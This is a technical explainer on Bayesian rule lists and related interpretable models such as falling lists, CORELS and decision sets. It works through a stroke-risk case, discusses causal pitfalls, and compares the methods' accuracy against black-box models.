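The raw shares were 7/8 and 3/12, or 88% and 25%. Adding the imaginary patients moves both towards 50%, but it would barely change the share in a group of several hundred.

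### Searching for probable lists

With a pool of 2,200 antecedents, there are more than 10²⁰ possible lists of six rules, so no computer can score them all. BRL samples lists by a method called Metropolis-Hastings, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from a random list drawn from the prior and repeatedly tries one of three changes, chosen at random: moving a rule to another position, adding a rule from the pool or removing one. It then decides whether to accept the change by calculating

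```
        p(new list | data) × Q(old list | new list)
ratio = -------------------------------------------
        p(old list | data) × Q(new list | old list)
```

Q(new list | old list) is the chance of proposing the new list from the old one. If the ratio is 1 or more, the search accepts the change. If it is lower, the search accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio and otherwise keeps the old list. Because it sometimes accepts a worse list, the search can escape from a list that no single change would improve. It needs only the ratio of two posteriors, so it doesn't have to add up the scores of all the possible lists.

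In the example with 20 patients, when the search proposes adding a rule to the empty list, it picks "previous stroke" only one time in 50. When it proposes removing a rule from the one-rule list, it always picks "previous stroke", the only rule there. Without Q to correct for this difference, the search would spend too much time at the empty list. With Q, the ratio for adding the rule is 1.13 × 50, or about 57, so the search always accepts the addition. The ratio for removing it is 1/57, so the search accepts about one removal in 57. If the search attempts additions and removals equally often, these rates balance when it spends 1.13 times as long at the one-rule list as at the empty one, which matches the ratio of their posterior probabilities.

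The early samples in a chain depend on where it started. Letham and colleagues therefore ran three chains from different starting lists and discarded the first half of each. They calculated the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. A value near 1 suggests that the chains have settled into the same distribution, so the researchers accepted results with a value below 1.05. On the stroke data, reaching this threshold took 50,000 steps in four of the five training runs and 100,000 in the other.

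They also tested whether the search could recover a known list. They generated 600 artificial data sets of between 100 and 5,000 cases, each from a random list of five rules drawn from a pool of 100. As the number of cases grew, the posterior concentrated on the true list. This is good evidence that the method works when a short list produced the data and the pool contains the right antecedents, but either condition may fail with medical records.

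Chains can also pass the convergence check without having converged. Letham and colleagues applied it to the logarithm of the posterior, a single number for each list, so chains could pass while visiting different lists with similar scores. *A Mixing Time Lower Bound for a Simplified Version of BART* (2022) gives some reason for concern. It studies a related method that samples decision trees. For a simplified version with one tree and fewer kinds of change, the number of steps needed grows at least exponentially with the number of data points. Predictions and intervals can then vary between runs. This result doesn't carry over directly to BRL, and Letham and colleagues argue that sampling is much easier in BRL because mined antecedents leave a far smaller space to search.

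### One list or many

The search produces thousands of lists, but a doctor can use only one. The faster version by Yang and colleagues aims to find the list with the highest posterior probability. *Decision Rules* states that BRL selects this list, but the 2015 method makes a different choice, called BRL-point.

To find BRL-point, the researchers calculate the average number of rules per sampled list and the average number of conditions per rule. They keep only the lists whose number of rules equals the first average rounded up or down, and whose own average number of conditions per rule lies between the second average rounded down and rounded up. They then choose the most probable of these lists.

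Letham and colleagues prefer this list because the most probable list may be much shorter than is typical. Suppose a one-rule list has a posterior probability of 10%, and thirty different three-rule lists have 3% each, all with one condition per rule. The one-rule list is the most probable, but there is a 90% probability that the right list has three rules. The average length is 2.8, so BRL-point considers lists of two or three rules and picks one of the thirty. Its length is more typical, but its probability is only 3%. This argument concerns which list best represents the posterior, and doesn't show that BRL-point will predict better than the shorter list.

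One of the stroke lists chosen in this way, with its wording slightly simplified, was:

```
IF       hemiplegia and age over 60            THEN  58.9%  (53.8–63.8%)
ELSE IF  cerebrovascular disorder              THEN  47.8%  (44.8–50.7%)
ELSE IF  transient ischaemic attack            THEN  23.8%  (19.5–28.4%)
ELSE IF  blocked or narrowed carotid artery,
         without infarction                    THEN  15.8%  (12.2–19.6%)
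ELSE IF  altered consciousness and age over 60 THEN  16.0%  (12.2–20.2%)
ELSE IF  age 70 or under                       THEN   4.6%  (3.9–5.4%)
ELSE                                                  8.7%  (7.9–9.6%)
```

Each percentage is the risk of a stroke in the year after a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation. Hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body, often caused by a severe stroke. A cerebrovascular disorder here indicates an earlier stroke, and a transient ischaemic attack is a "mini-stroke". The carotid arteries supply the brain, and infarction is the death of tissue that has lost its blood supply.

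The 60-year-old man whose only risk factor is high blood pressure matches none of the first five rules, so the list gives him a stroke risk of 4.6% regardless of his blood pressure. That is about five times the 0.9% that corresponds to his CHA2DS2-VASc score, but the list comes from a group in which 14% had a stroke within a year. His doctor can see from the list exactly where the 4.6% comes from, but not whether it applies to patients at her clinic.

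BRL can also use all the sampled lists. This version, BRL-post, finds the line that applies to the patient in each list and averages the predictions, giving more weight to more probable lists:

```
predicted risk = sum over lists d of  p(d | data) × (a + 1) / (a + b + 2)
```

Here a and b are the counts at the line of d that applies to the patient. In practice, BRL-post approximates the sum using the sampled lists. If the one-rule list and the empty list were the only possibilities in the example with 20 patients, their posterior probabilities would be 53% and 47%. For a patient with a previous stroke, the one-rule list predicts 80% and the empty list 50%, so BRL-post predicts about 66%. For any other patient, it predicts about 39%.

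People can follow an average over two lists but not over thousands, and Letham and colleagues accept that BRL-post is no longer interpretable, although it ranked stroke patients slightly better than BRL-point. They suggest predicting with BRL-post and showing the user several individual lists as example explanations. This brings back the problem of fidelity, because an individual list may give a different prediction from the average. A doctor shown the one-rule list above would read 80%, when the prediction it is meant to explain is 66%.

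### What the credible intervals leave out

The intervals in brackets describe uncertainty about the risk at one line, assuming that the list is right. Once BRL has counted the patients at a line, the posterior for their shared risk is

```
θⱼ | data, d  ~  Beta(aⱼ + 1, bⱼ + 1)
```

and the 95% credible interval contains the middle 95% of this distribution. For patients with a previous stroke in the small example, Beta(8, 2) gives the interval of 52–97%. It is wide because the line has only eight patients. The interval for cerebrovascular disorder in the stroke list is much narrower because far more patients reached that line.

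The intervals leave out uncertainty about which list is right. The empty list predicts a risk of 50% for the same eight patients, which is below the interval of 52–97%. If only two lists were possible, the empty list would have a 47% chance of being the right one, but a reader who relied on the interval alone would think a 50% risk was very unlikely.

How much this matters depends on how far the plausible lists disagree. In *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022) used the COMPAS data on re-arrest to find every short rule list whose error rate was within one percentage point of the best list's. One of these lists made a different prediction from the best list for 11% of defendants. For 29% of defendants, at least one list in the collection made the opposite prediction from the best one.

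These were lists that predict yes or no, not BRL lists. A small difference in risk can turn a yes into a no when someone is close to the dividing line, so the 29% may exaggerate how much the underlying risks differ. But a changed answer is still a problem for anyone who must make a yes-or-no decision from the list.

Letham and colleagues acknowledge that many lists may be equally good and that nobody can tell in advance which one the algorithm will return. They found considerable overlap between the antecedents in the five stroke lists, each learned from a different four-fifths of the patients. This is encouraging, although any two of those training sets shared three-quarters of their patients. Yang and colleagues report that lists learned from different parts of a data set generally differ but tend to use similar rules.

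Their experiment on finished games of noughts and crosses shows that a reader could learn different reasons from two good lists for the same task, which was to predict whether X had won. One training run produced a list of the eight ways for X to get three in a row. Another produced a list of the eight ways for O to do so, and predicted a win for X in all other cases. The second list was almost as accurate, since it fails only when nobody wins.

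Letham and colleagues advise users who want stable predictions to use the full posterior, but this means giving up the single readable list. As a compromise, a hospital could show the doctor one list along with the range of risks that the other probable lists give her patient, since the sampled lists already contain this information. It might also compare all the good lists directly. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) reports that a modified version of its search algorithm is guaranteed to find every near-optimal rule list up to a chosen depth.

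### Why a line can't be read alone

As the Titanic list showed, each line has an unstated condition that no earlier rule applies. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024) describes a flight that leaves a large hub at 18:30 in a December snowfall. The flight satisfies both a rule for winter snow, which gives a 72% chance of delay, and a rule for evening departures from large hubs, which gives 35%. In a rule list, the rule that comes first decides the prediction.

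Likewise, in the stroke list, the 24% risk for patients who have had a mini-stroke excludes those who have also had a full stroke. Those patients fall under earlier rules, where the risk is 48% or more.

Other lines besides the final "else" therefore also need the earlier rules to explain them. Yang and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification*, argue that the explanation of any prediction must include every preceding rule along with the one that applied. The man of 60 has a predicted risk of 4.6% because he is 70 or under and matches none of the five earlier antecedents. A woman of 65 who has had a mini-stroke is also under 70, but her predicted risk is at least five times as high.

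The hidden conditions also make a list awkward to edit. Inserting a rule near the top can remove patients from the lines below it, so the percentages on all those lines may need recalculating. In the example with 20 patients, adding a rule for previous stroke changed the risk on the "else" line from 50% to 29%, although its wording stayed the same.

### Why a predictive rule isn't a causal one

A rule can predict well without describing what causes the outcome or what would happen if the doctor acted differently. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a 1990s project that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that those at high risk could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. One of the project's systems learned a rule that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

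The pattern was real because patients with both asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. If doctors had used the rule to send these patients home, they would have taken away the treatment that kept the risk low.

The project had also trained neural networks, which were more accurate, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. They could have fixed the problem with asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. This is a strong argument for readable models, but it relies on a reader who knows enough to be suspicious. Caruana and colleagues' later model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or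 more aggressive care, but said that this needed further investigation.

Their remedy was to remove such terms or change them by hand. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects that this doesn't address the main problem. The model predicted who would die given the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know who would die if sent home. Even after the suspicious terms are corrected, the predictions for all other patients still assume the usual hospital care.

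Removing a misleading rule from a rule list can also distort the lines below it. The asthma patients would then be covered by later lines, and if the hospital recalculated the percentages, their good survival would make the other patients on those lines look safer too. The reader would no longer see asthma in the list, but it would still affect the percentages.

Rules about drugs are especially easy to misread. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh et al., 2024) describes a New Zealand model that estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. For one woman who takes medication for high blood pressure, the model estimates a risk of 11%. If the input is changed to say that she doesn't take it, the estimate falls to 8%. This is no reason for her to stop taking it, because people who take the drug have often had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk, and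 the model doesn't include that history. BRL could learn a similar rule, since its pool for the stroke study included antecedents about drugs.

Ignoring treatment doesn't solve the problem, because a model that does so predicts the risk under whatever care the patients in its data received, as van Geloven and colleagues explain. The stroke list uses only what was in the record before the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, so it ignores who started an anticoagulant afterwards. The 4.6% risk it gives the 60-year-old man is therefore an average over treated and untreated patients.

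His doctor needs to know his risk without the drug and his risk with it. If many of the patients behind the 4.6% were already taking anticoagulants, the true risk without treatment would be higher than that. If she then reduced 4.6% by 65% to get his risk with the drug, about 1.6%, she would underestimate how much the drug could help him. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend building models that predict the outcome under each treatment the doctor is considering, using either randomised trials or methods designed for causal questions. Such a model could also be a short rule list, but whether its predictions could be read causally would depend on the data and assumptions behind it.

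## Later methods for learning rule lists and rule sets

The methods that followed BRL mostly address weaknesses narrower than the causal problem. BRL's search is slow and provides no proof that the list it finds is the best one. The risks can appear in any order, and most lines make sense only together with the lines above them. BRL also depends on a pool of mined antecedents, fixed ranges for numbers such as age, and settings the user must choose.

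### A faster search

Most of the computing time goes on working out which line applies to each patient, because the search has to do this for every list it tries. Yang and colleagues kept BRL's prior and likelihood but reorganised this step. Before the search begins, their program stores each antecedent as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every patient who satisfies it. To find the patients left for the second rule, it takes that rule's row and blanks out everyone the first rule has already caught:

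```
previous stroke            1 1 0 0 1 0
age over 70                1 0 1 0 1 1
left for the second rule   0 0 1 0 0 1
```

A processor can do this for many patients in a single operation. With about a million patients, a row takes up 128 kilobytes, which fits in the processor's fast memory. Changing a rule can't affect which patients matched the rules above it, so the program recalculates only from that rule down, which cuts the running time by about half.

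Yang and colleagues also proved two results that narrow the search for the most probable list. One limits the list's length. With ten yes-or-no features, λ = 3 and about 100 cases of each outcome, the list has at most about 36 rules. The other shows that the list can't start with certain sequences of rules, so the search can skip every list that does.

The researchers timed four versions of the program on census data, where the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. All four used the same rules and took 5,000 steps in each of 20 chains. The final version, written in the programming language C, was more than 100 times as fast as the original in Python. Each step became faster, but the comparison doesn't show that the search needs fewer steps.

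A fast search can still return a long list. For the census data, the program took about 18 seconds to produce a list of 18 rules. The fifteenth rule gives husbands a 12.6% chance of earning more than $50,000. Earlier rules cover married people who finished high school or went to college, so this one mostly describes husbands who did neither. A reader who saw only this rule would badly underestimate how likely husbands are to earn that much.

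### Putting the highest risks first

A doctor with a full waiting room wants to find the patients at highest risk quickly. The BRL stroke list doesn't quite allow this, since the group with a risk of 4.6% comes before the final group, whose risk is 8.7%. Wang and Rudin (2015), in *Falling Rule Lists*, require that the risk never rises from one line to the next. Their model builds the risks from the bottom up, using odds:

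```
odds at "else"  =  K
odds at line j  =  odds at the next line down × γⱼ,   where γⱼ ≥ 1
risk            =  odds ÷ (1 + odds)
```

If the odds at "else" are 1 to 9, the risk there is 10%. If γ (gamma) is 3 for the line above, that line's odds are three times as high, or 1 to 3, which is a risk of 25%. Since γ can't be less than 1, the risk never rises as you go down any list the model allows.

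Wang and Rudin applied the method to about 8,000 patients at a US hospital to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. The first line of the list covers patients with bed sores who had missed appointments, and puts their risk at 33%. The final group has a risk of 0.9%. A nurse who wants to follow up everyone with a risk above 20% can stop reading after the third line.

A falling list can't remove a low-risk group early, even if doing so would make the rest of the list much simpler. This restriction lowered performance only slightly on the readmission data, where the falling list had an AUC of 0.80 against 0.82 for the best method tested, but on a set of spam emails the figures were 0.91 and 0.97.

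The constraint can also reject a list because of a meaningless difference in risk. In the stroke list, the fourth and fifth lines have risks of 15.8% and 16.0%, so a strictly falling list couldn't have them in that order, although the gap is much smaller than the uncertainty about either figure. Chen and Rudin (2018), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, give an extreme case with 19 people, 14 of whom have the outcome. Every available antecedent covers 11 people, eight of whom have the outcome. The risk is 8/11, or 73%, for the people who match and 6/8, or 75%, for the others. No antecedent can come first, so the only possible falling list has only the "else" line.

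Chen and Rudin therefore also offer "softly falling" lists. The search for these penalises a rise in risk but doesn't forbid it. The program then lowers any figure that exceeds one above it, so the "else" line in the example would show 73%. The figures no longer rise down the list, but that line no longer shows the share of its people who had the outcome.

Their method looks for the list with the lowest total penalty, which counts each missed case as w times as bad as a false alarm and adds a penalty for every rule. They prove that the best strictly falling list has no rule for a group whose risk is 1/(1 + w) or less. If missing a stroke is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the list has no rules for groups at 10% or below. The 60-year-old man with atrial fibrillation would probably share the final line with people over 70. That is fine if everyone below 10% gets the same treatment, but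 it does little to help a doctor weigh the man's particular risk against his preferences.

*Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) keeps the falling order but allows the list to branch, so different patients can follow different paths. On 21 data sets, the trees generally made fewer errors than falling lists, but needed more questions to reach a prediction for the cases that mattered most. On data about car quality, the error was about 14% for the trees and 38% for the lists. However, these lists could use only one condition per line, whereas Wang and Rudin allowed two, so the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of branching. The experiments did not test whether people find a branching model harder to follow.

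### Proving that a list is the best

BRL's search can run for a long time without revealing how much better the best list might be. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, solved this problem for a simpler kind of list, which predicts yes or no. Their program, CORELS, looks for the list d that minimises

```
R(d)  =  share of training cases misclassified  +  λ × number of rules
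```

In this formula λ is the penalty for each rule, whereas in BRL it was the desired length of the list. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point.

CORELS builds lists from the top, one rule at a time, using a technique called branch and bound. If the opening rules misclassify someone, later rules can't correct the mistake because they are never applied to that person. Any list that starts with these rules will therefore have at least the errors and penalties counted so far.

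Suppose λ is 0.01 and the best complete list so far scores 0.35. If two opening rules already misclassify 34% of cases, every list that starts with them will score at least 0.36. The program can discard all of those lists, perhaps millions, without examining them. It also discards any list with a rule that correctly classifies less than a fraction λ of the cases. When two openings contain the same rules in a different order, it keeps only the better one. Once it has examined or excluded every possible list, the best one it has found is certain to be optimal.

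On problems with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and took up to about ten minutes to prove that it was the best. From records in Broward County, Florida, it learned this list for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years:

```
IF       age 18–20 and male                 THEN  yes
ELSE IF  age 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences   THEN  yes
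ELSE IF  more than 3 prior offences         THEN  yes
ELSE                                              no
```

Angelino and colleagues found it about as accurate as COMPAS, with its more than 130 inputs.

The certificate applies only to the training data, the chosen λ and the pool of candidate rules, so it doesn't guarantee that the list will predict well for new defendants. Another list may score almost as well but give some defendants the opposite prediction.

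A judge also learns less from this list than from one made by BRL. A 19-year-old man with no record and a 40-year-old man with ten prior offences both get a "yes", and the list doesn't show how their risks differ. Angelino and colleagues say their models can't be used to make policy, because the models are not causal and leave out the costs of true and false positives and of gathering information.

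### Rules that can be read separately

The order of the rules is a problem in all these lists. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, add that it is especially a problem when there are many possible outcomes, because outcomes that come later in the list get only the cases that earlier rules leave over. When they trained BRL on records of patients with six diseases, the list had no rule for two rare blood cancers. They propose a rule set instead, with no "else" between the rules.

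Their method mines antecedents much as BRL does. It then looks for the set with the highest weighted total of seven scores, which reward:

- having few rules
- having few conditions in those rules
- little overlap between rules that predict the same class
- little overlap between rules that predict different classes
- having at least one rule for every class
- few cases that a rule covers but misclassifies
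- many cases that at least one rule classifies correctly.

The first five make the set easier to read, and the last two make it accurate. Lakkaraju and colleagues used 5% of the data to choose the weights, looking for the highest AUC among sets that met limits such as at most 15 rules and at most 15% of cases left uncovered.

Finding the best set is computationally hard, but their search guarantees an expected score of at least roughly two-fifths of the maximum. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because most of the scores start from a large number and subtract points for faults, and a set with no rules has no faults of this kind. With 1,000 cases, 100 candidate antecedents and equal weights, the empty set would get more than 99.9% of the maximum. The guarantee is therefore little help in judging the method's usefulness, which depends on the weights and on how well the search does in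 practice.

Rules without an "else" can contradict each other. In one example set, a rule predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and another predicts diabetes for smokers aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a certain level. A 62-year-old smoker could match both. The program then follows the rule with the higher F1 score on the training data. The F1 score combines how often the rule is right with how many cases of the disease it finds. If a patient matches no rule, the program predicts the most common class.

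These fallbacks decided between 14% and 22% of predictions. For those patients, reading a single rule isn't enough to know what the model will predict. Still, in tests by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people answered questions about the rule sets faster and more accurately than questions about the lists.

Rules cannot contradict each other if they all predict the same outcome. The rule sets in *A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) classify a case as positive if it satisfies at least one rule and as negative otherwise. The recidivism list from CORELS happens to have this form. Its three rules all predict "yes", so a reader can apply them in any order.

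Like BRL, the method combines a prior with a likelihood. One version of the prior draws the number of rules and the number of conditions in each from Poisson distributions. The other sorts the candidate rules by length and lets the user make long rules less likely than short ones. The likelihood depends only on how many positive and negative cases match some rule and how many match none:

```
p(outcomes | set) ∝ B(TP + α₊, FP + β₊) × B(TN + α₋, FN + β₋)

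TP, FP = positive and negative cases that match at least one rule
TN, FN = negative and positive cases that match no rule
B(x, y) = Γ(x) × Γ(y) ÷ Γ(x + y)
```

This is how BRL would score a list with a single rule that joined all the model's antecedents with "or", apart from the choice of imaginary cases (the α and β terms). The model can therefore distinguish only two levels of risk, however many rules it has.

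The negative cases also have no rule of their own. If a bank's rules describe who gets a loan, a rejected applicant can learn only that she met none of them. The bank could give her a specific reason more easily if the rules described who is refused. Wang and colleagues studied a lower-stakes problem, predicting which drivers would accept a coupon for a nearby coffee house, and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to supply the data.

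### Fewer settings and no mined pool

BRL's users have to choose a list length and a rule size before they know what the data will support. Proença and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, avoid most such choices with the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which prefers the model that allows the shortest complete description of the data. *Seqret* (2025) gives the usual two-part version:

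```
total length  =  L(model)  +  L(data | model)
```

Both lengths are in bits. A rule is worth adding if it saves more bits in describing the outcomes than it takes to write down. This criterion is closely related to BRL's posterior, because describing an event with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. In the earlier example with 20 patients, the rule about previous strokes made the outcomes 18.8 times as likely, which saves 4.2 bits. With 50 antecedents to choose from, writing down the rule takes 4.1 bits under BRL's prior, so adding it saves only about 0.1 bits overall.

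Proença and van Leeuwen's algorithm, Classy, uses fixed codes instead of priors that the user has to adjust. It also handles more than two classes, unlike the fast version of BRL by Yang and colleagues. For a data set of 101 animals in seven classes, it found a list of four rules that was 87% accurate on test data. One rule assigns equal probabilities to reptile and amphibian if an animal reaches it and gives no milk, which is more informative than a single guess.

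Classy builds its lists greedily, so a poor early choice can affect every rule below it, as in the older tree algorithms. Proença and van Leeuwen treat small models as easier to interpret, which is plausible, but the number of rules is only a rough guide to how well people will understand a model.

*Seqret* applies the same principle to rules about sequences of events, where the description must also include the delay between a trigger and what follows. *RIMRULE* (2026) uses it to learn rules that help language-model agents work with tools. Those rules are meant to improve what the agent does, so their success wouldn't show that a doctor or loan officer could use them.

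Other researchers have tried to avoid mining. In *Bayes Point Rule Set Learning*, Aiolli, Bergamin and colleagues (2022) complain that mining makes Bayesian rule lists slow and memory-intensive. Their method starts with one positive case and treats its full description as a rule. It then drops conditions so that the rule covers more positive cases, as long as it doesn't start to cover negative ones. A condition found in 2% of patients could enter such a rule, which was impossible in the stroke study.

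By default, though, these rules allow no exceptions. Even in the highest-risk group on the stroke list, about 41% of patients did not have a stroke. The user would have to let each rule cover many negative cases, or the rules would become so specific that they described individual patients.

Neural methods are designed to remove the fixed ranges as well. An ordinary rule such as "age over 70" is either true or false, so a tiny change to the cut-off usually doesn't change the predictions. This is a problem for gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, because it relies on measuring the effect of small changes. Neural methods therefore replace true and false with degrees of truth during training, so that the cut-off can move gradually to a better value. Xu, Walter and Vreeken's neural rule lists, which *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) cites, learn the ranges,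 the rules and their order together.

*Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025) warns that many rule-based models trained by gradient descent contain large numbers of rules whose effects add up, which makes their reasoning very hard to follow. Its method keeps the model small by letting the user limit the number of rules and conditions, and it bases each prediction on the rule that is true to the highest degree. To check a prediction, a reader may have to compare several degrees of truth, which is harder than finding the first rule that applies in a rule list.

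*Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) extends neural rule learning to raw sequences by grouping similar stretches of data into patterns that can serve as conditions in rules. A doctor could understand such a rule only if she could tell what the patterns were.

### Many good models instead of one

Most of these programs return one model at a time. If a doctor objects to a rule, the analyst has to change the settings, run the program again and hope for a better model. Babbar and colleagues regard this slow exchange as a major drawback of earlier algorithms for falling lists. Their program returns every falling tree it finds with a near-best score. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) sets out the same task for rule sets.

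Exact methods for decision trees can need time and memory that grow exponentially with the number of features and the depth of the tree, because there are so many possible trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* describes a shortcut. For each possible first question in a tree, the algorithm quickly completes a reasonably good tree. If that tree scores too badly, the algorithm drops the question. Otherwise, it explores the branches in the same way. It can miss a good tree when the quickly completed one is poor, but in tests it regularly recovered almost the whole collection of good trees.

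Once a hospital has the collection, it can search for a model with some further property, such as not using a particular drug as a condition. This is much easier than specifying every preference in advance. But leaving a condition out of a list doesn't remove its influence on the percentages, as the asthma example showed.

For several of their data sets, Babbar and colleagues found only two or three near-optimal falling lists, few enough for an expert to compare. For the COMPAS data, they found an average of about 155. Nobody is likely to read that many, so someone has to decide which properties to look for in a list, and that decision could change the prediction for a particular defendant.

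## Tests on data: do readable rules cost accuracy?

Having many readable models to choose from is of little use if they all predict much worse than a black box. To measure the loss in accuracy, researchers train several kinds of model on the same records and test them on cases not used in training.

### The stroke study

Letham and colleagues ran such a test on the Medicaid records from which BRL learned its stroke list. All 12,586 patients had records for the year before and the year after their diagnosis, and 1,786 had a stroke in the year after. Because the researchers required a full year of records after diagnosis, they may have left out patients who died during that year, including some who died of a stroke.

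Each method was trained on four-fifths of the patients and tested on the rest, five times, with a different test group each time. The methods included random forests, which average hundreds of decision trees, and a support vector machine, which separates the two outcomes with a boundary too complicated to read. CART and C5.0 are standard algorithms for learning a single decision tree.

Two scores that doctors already use needed no training. CHADS2 gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke, mini-stroke or blocked vessel. CHA2DS2-VASc extends it with vascular disease, female sex and an age of 65 to 74. These were the average AUCs, with separate tests for women and men:

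| Method | Readable? | All patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRL-point (one list) | yes | 0.756 | 0.747 | 0.738 |
| CHADS2 | yes | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.730 |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | yes | 0.677 | 0.671 | 0.701 |
| CART | yes | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.581 |
| C5.0 | yes | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.539 |
| Logistic regression | depends on its size | 0.767 | 0.755 | 0.739 |
| Support vector machine | no | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.753 |
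| Random forests | no | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.773 |
| BRL-post (many lists) | no | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.778 |

BRL-point, the single list a doctor would see, did better than both medical scores and both tree methods. Random forests scored 0.018 higher than BRL-point. This means that in 1,000 pairs of patients, each with one patient who had a stroke and one who didn't, random forests would rank the stroke patient higher about 18 more times, counting a tie as half.

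BRL-post matched the best method by averaging thousands of lists, but people can't read the result. Part of its advantage over a single list may come from breaking ties. A single list has only seven levels of risk, so many pairs of patients get the same one, and averaging over thousands of lists can separate them.

The results for men, of whom there were only 4,218, are less favourable to the single list. BRL-point beat CHADS2 by 0.008, far less than either method's scores varied between test groups, and BRL-point's gap to random forests grew to 0.035.

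Letham and colleagues counted the decision trees as the only other readable methods they had trained, but logistic regression may be readable too. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the version they used can drop many features by setting their weights to zero. It scored 0.767 after about three seconds of training, compared with 21 minutes for BRL. A doctor could use it much as she uses CHADS2 if it kept only a handful of features, but not if it kept several hundred.

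BRL also had an advantage over the two medical scores because it was trained and tested on patients from the same insurance programme. CHADS2 had been calibrated on 1,733 people in Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people. BRL's list might lose some of its lead in a hospital with different patients.

BRL-point's AUC was 0.079 higher than that of CHA2DS2-VASc, and the AUC of the neural network that Jung and colleagues built from Korean records was 0.076 higher. The patients were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that much of a black box's gain over an old score may come from learning from a large set of records, which a readable model can also do.

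The list and the scores can differ sharply on a patient's risk. A woman of 72 with heart failure, high blood pressure and diabetes has three CHADS2 points. None of these conditions appears on the stroke list, so her age puts her on the last line, with a risk of 8.7%, the same as a woman of 72 with none of the three. A man of 62 who has had a mini-stroke has only two CHADS2 points, but the list puts his risk at 23.8%.

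CHADS2 therefore ranks the woman above the man, and the list reverses that order. The AUCs suggest that the list's ordering is right more often among Medicaid patients. Still, a doctor might reasonably ask why heart failure makes no difference to the list's ranking.

### Problems with a short answer

BRL did best on problems that a short list can solve exactly. In the artificial data sets from which it recovered a hidden list, each case had a one-half probability of satisfying each of the 100 candidate rules, independently of the others. Real conditions overlap much more. For example, people with diabetes often have high blood pressure. The researchers also drew each rule's predicted probability from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1, so most rules were very informative. In the stroke list, by contrast, only one line has a risk above 50%, at 59%.

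Noughts and crosses is an even better fit. In Letham and colleagues' test, BRL classified every board correctly. Random forests and the support vector machine got 99% right, logistic regression 98%, C5.0 94% and CART 90%. A decision tree can represent the perfect answer, but C5.0 and CART build their trees one split at a time and didn't find it. This is good evidence for searching over whole lists.

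The tic-tac-toe test is much weaker evidence about medicine, because chance plays no part in whether a finished board contains three Xs in a row. The researchers also set BRL's desired length to eight rules and its desired rule size to three conditions, matching the known answer, whereas nobody knows the right length and rule size for a stroke model in advance.

Yang and colleagues tested their faster version of BRL on public data sets, with less help of this kind. On census data about income, it did slightly worse than several black boxes but better than two tree algorithms, CART and C4.5. On data about which mushrooms are edible, most methods got perfect scores, so the results hardly distinguish them.

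### When other researchers ran the tests

BRL looked much worse when Lakkaraju and colleagues compared it with their decision sets. They used records of 86,152 defendants released on bail, 21,713 school students and 150,743 patients. Each task had between three and six possible outcomes. For bail, for instance, the model had to distinguish defendants who would cause no problem from those who would miss a court date, commit a non-violent crime or commit a violent one. The table gives the AUCs, along with the number of rules each rule-based model used for the medical data:

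| Method | Bail | School | Medical | Rules (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRL | 0.672 | 0.725 | 0.592 | 11 |
| Decision sets | 0.698 | 0.751 | 0.612 | 12 |
| CBA (older rule lists) | 0.707 | 0.760 | 0.630 | 32 |
| CN2 (older rule sets) | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.648 | 38 |
| Decision tree | 0.701 | 0.753 | 0.633 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.664 | 0.738 | 0.600 | – |
| Random forests | 0.709 | 0.771 | 0.639 | – |
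| Gradient boosting | 0.712 | 0.772 | 0.642 | – |

BRL came last on the school and medical data and second to last on the bail data. It trailed the best method by 0.04 to 0.06, two to three times the gap in the stroke study.

Among the rule-based models, the two short ones, BRL and decision sets, also did worse on the medical data than the two long ones. CN2 had the highest AUC of all the models, above both large ensembles, but it needed 38 rules with almost ten conditions each, which is too long for anyone to use.

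The comparison may have put BRL at an unnecessary disadvantage. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried values from 2 to 25 for both the desired list length and the desired number of conditions per rule. They never tried one condition per rule, the setting Letham and colleagues used for stroke. It isn't clear how much difference this made.

Each of these groups tested its own method against rivals and found that it did well. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, warn that comparisons made to introduce a new model can favour it unintentionally. A researcher knows her own method best and has more reason to keep adjusting it.

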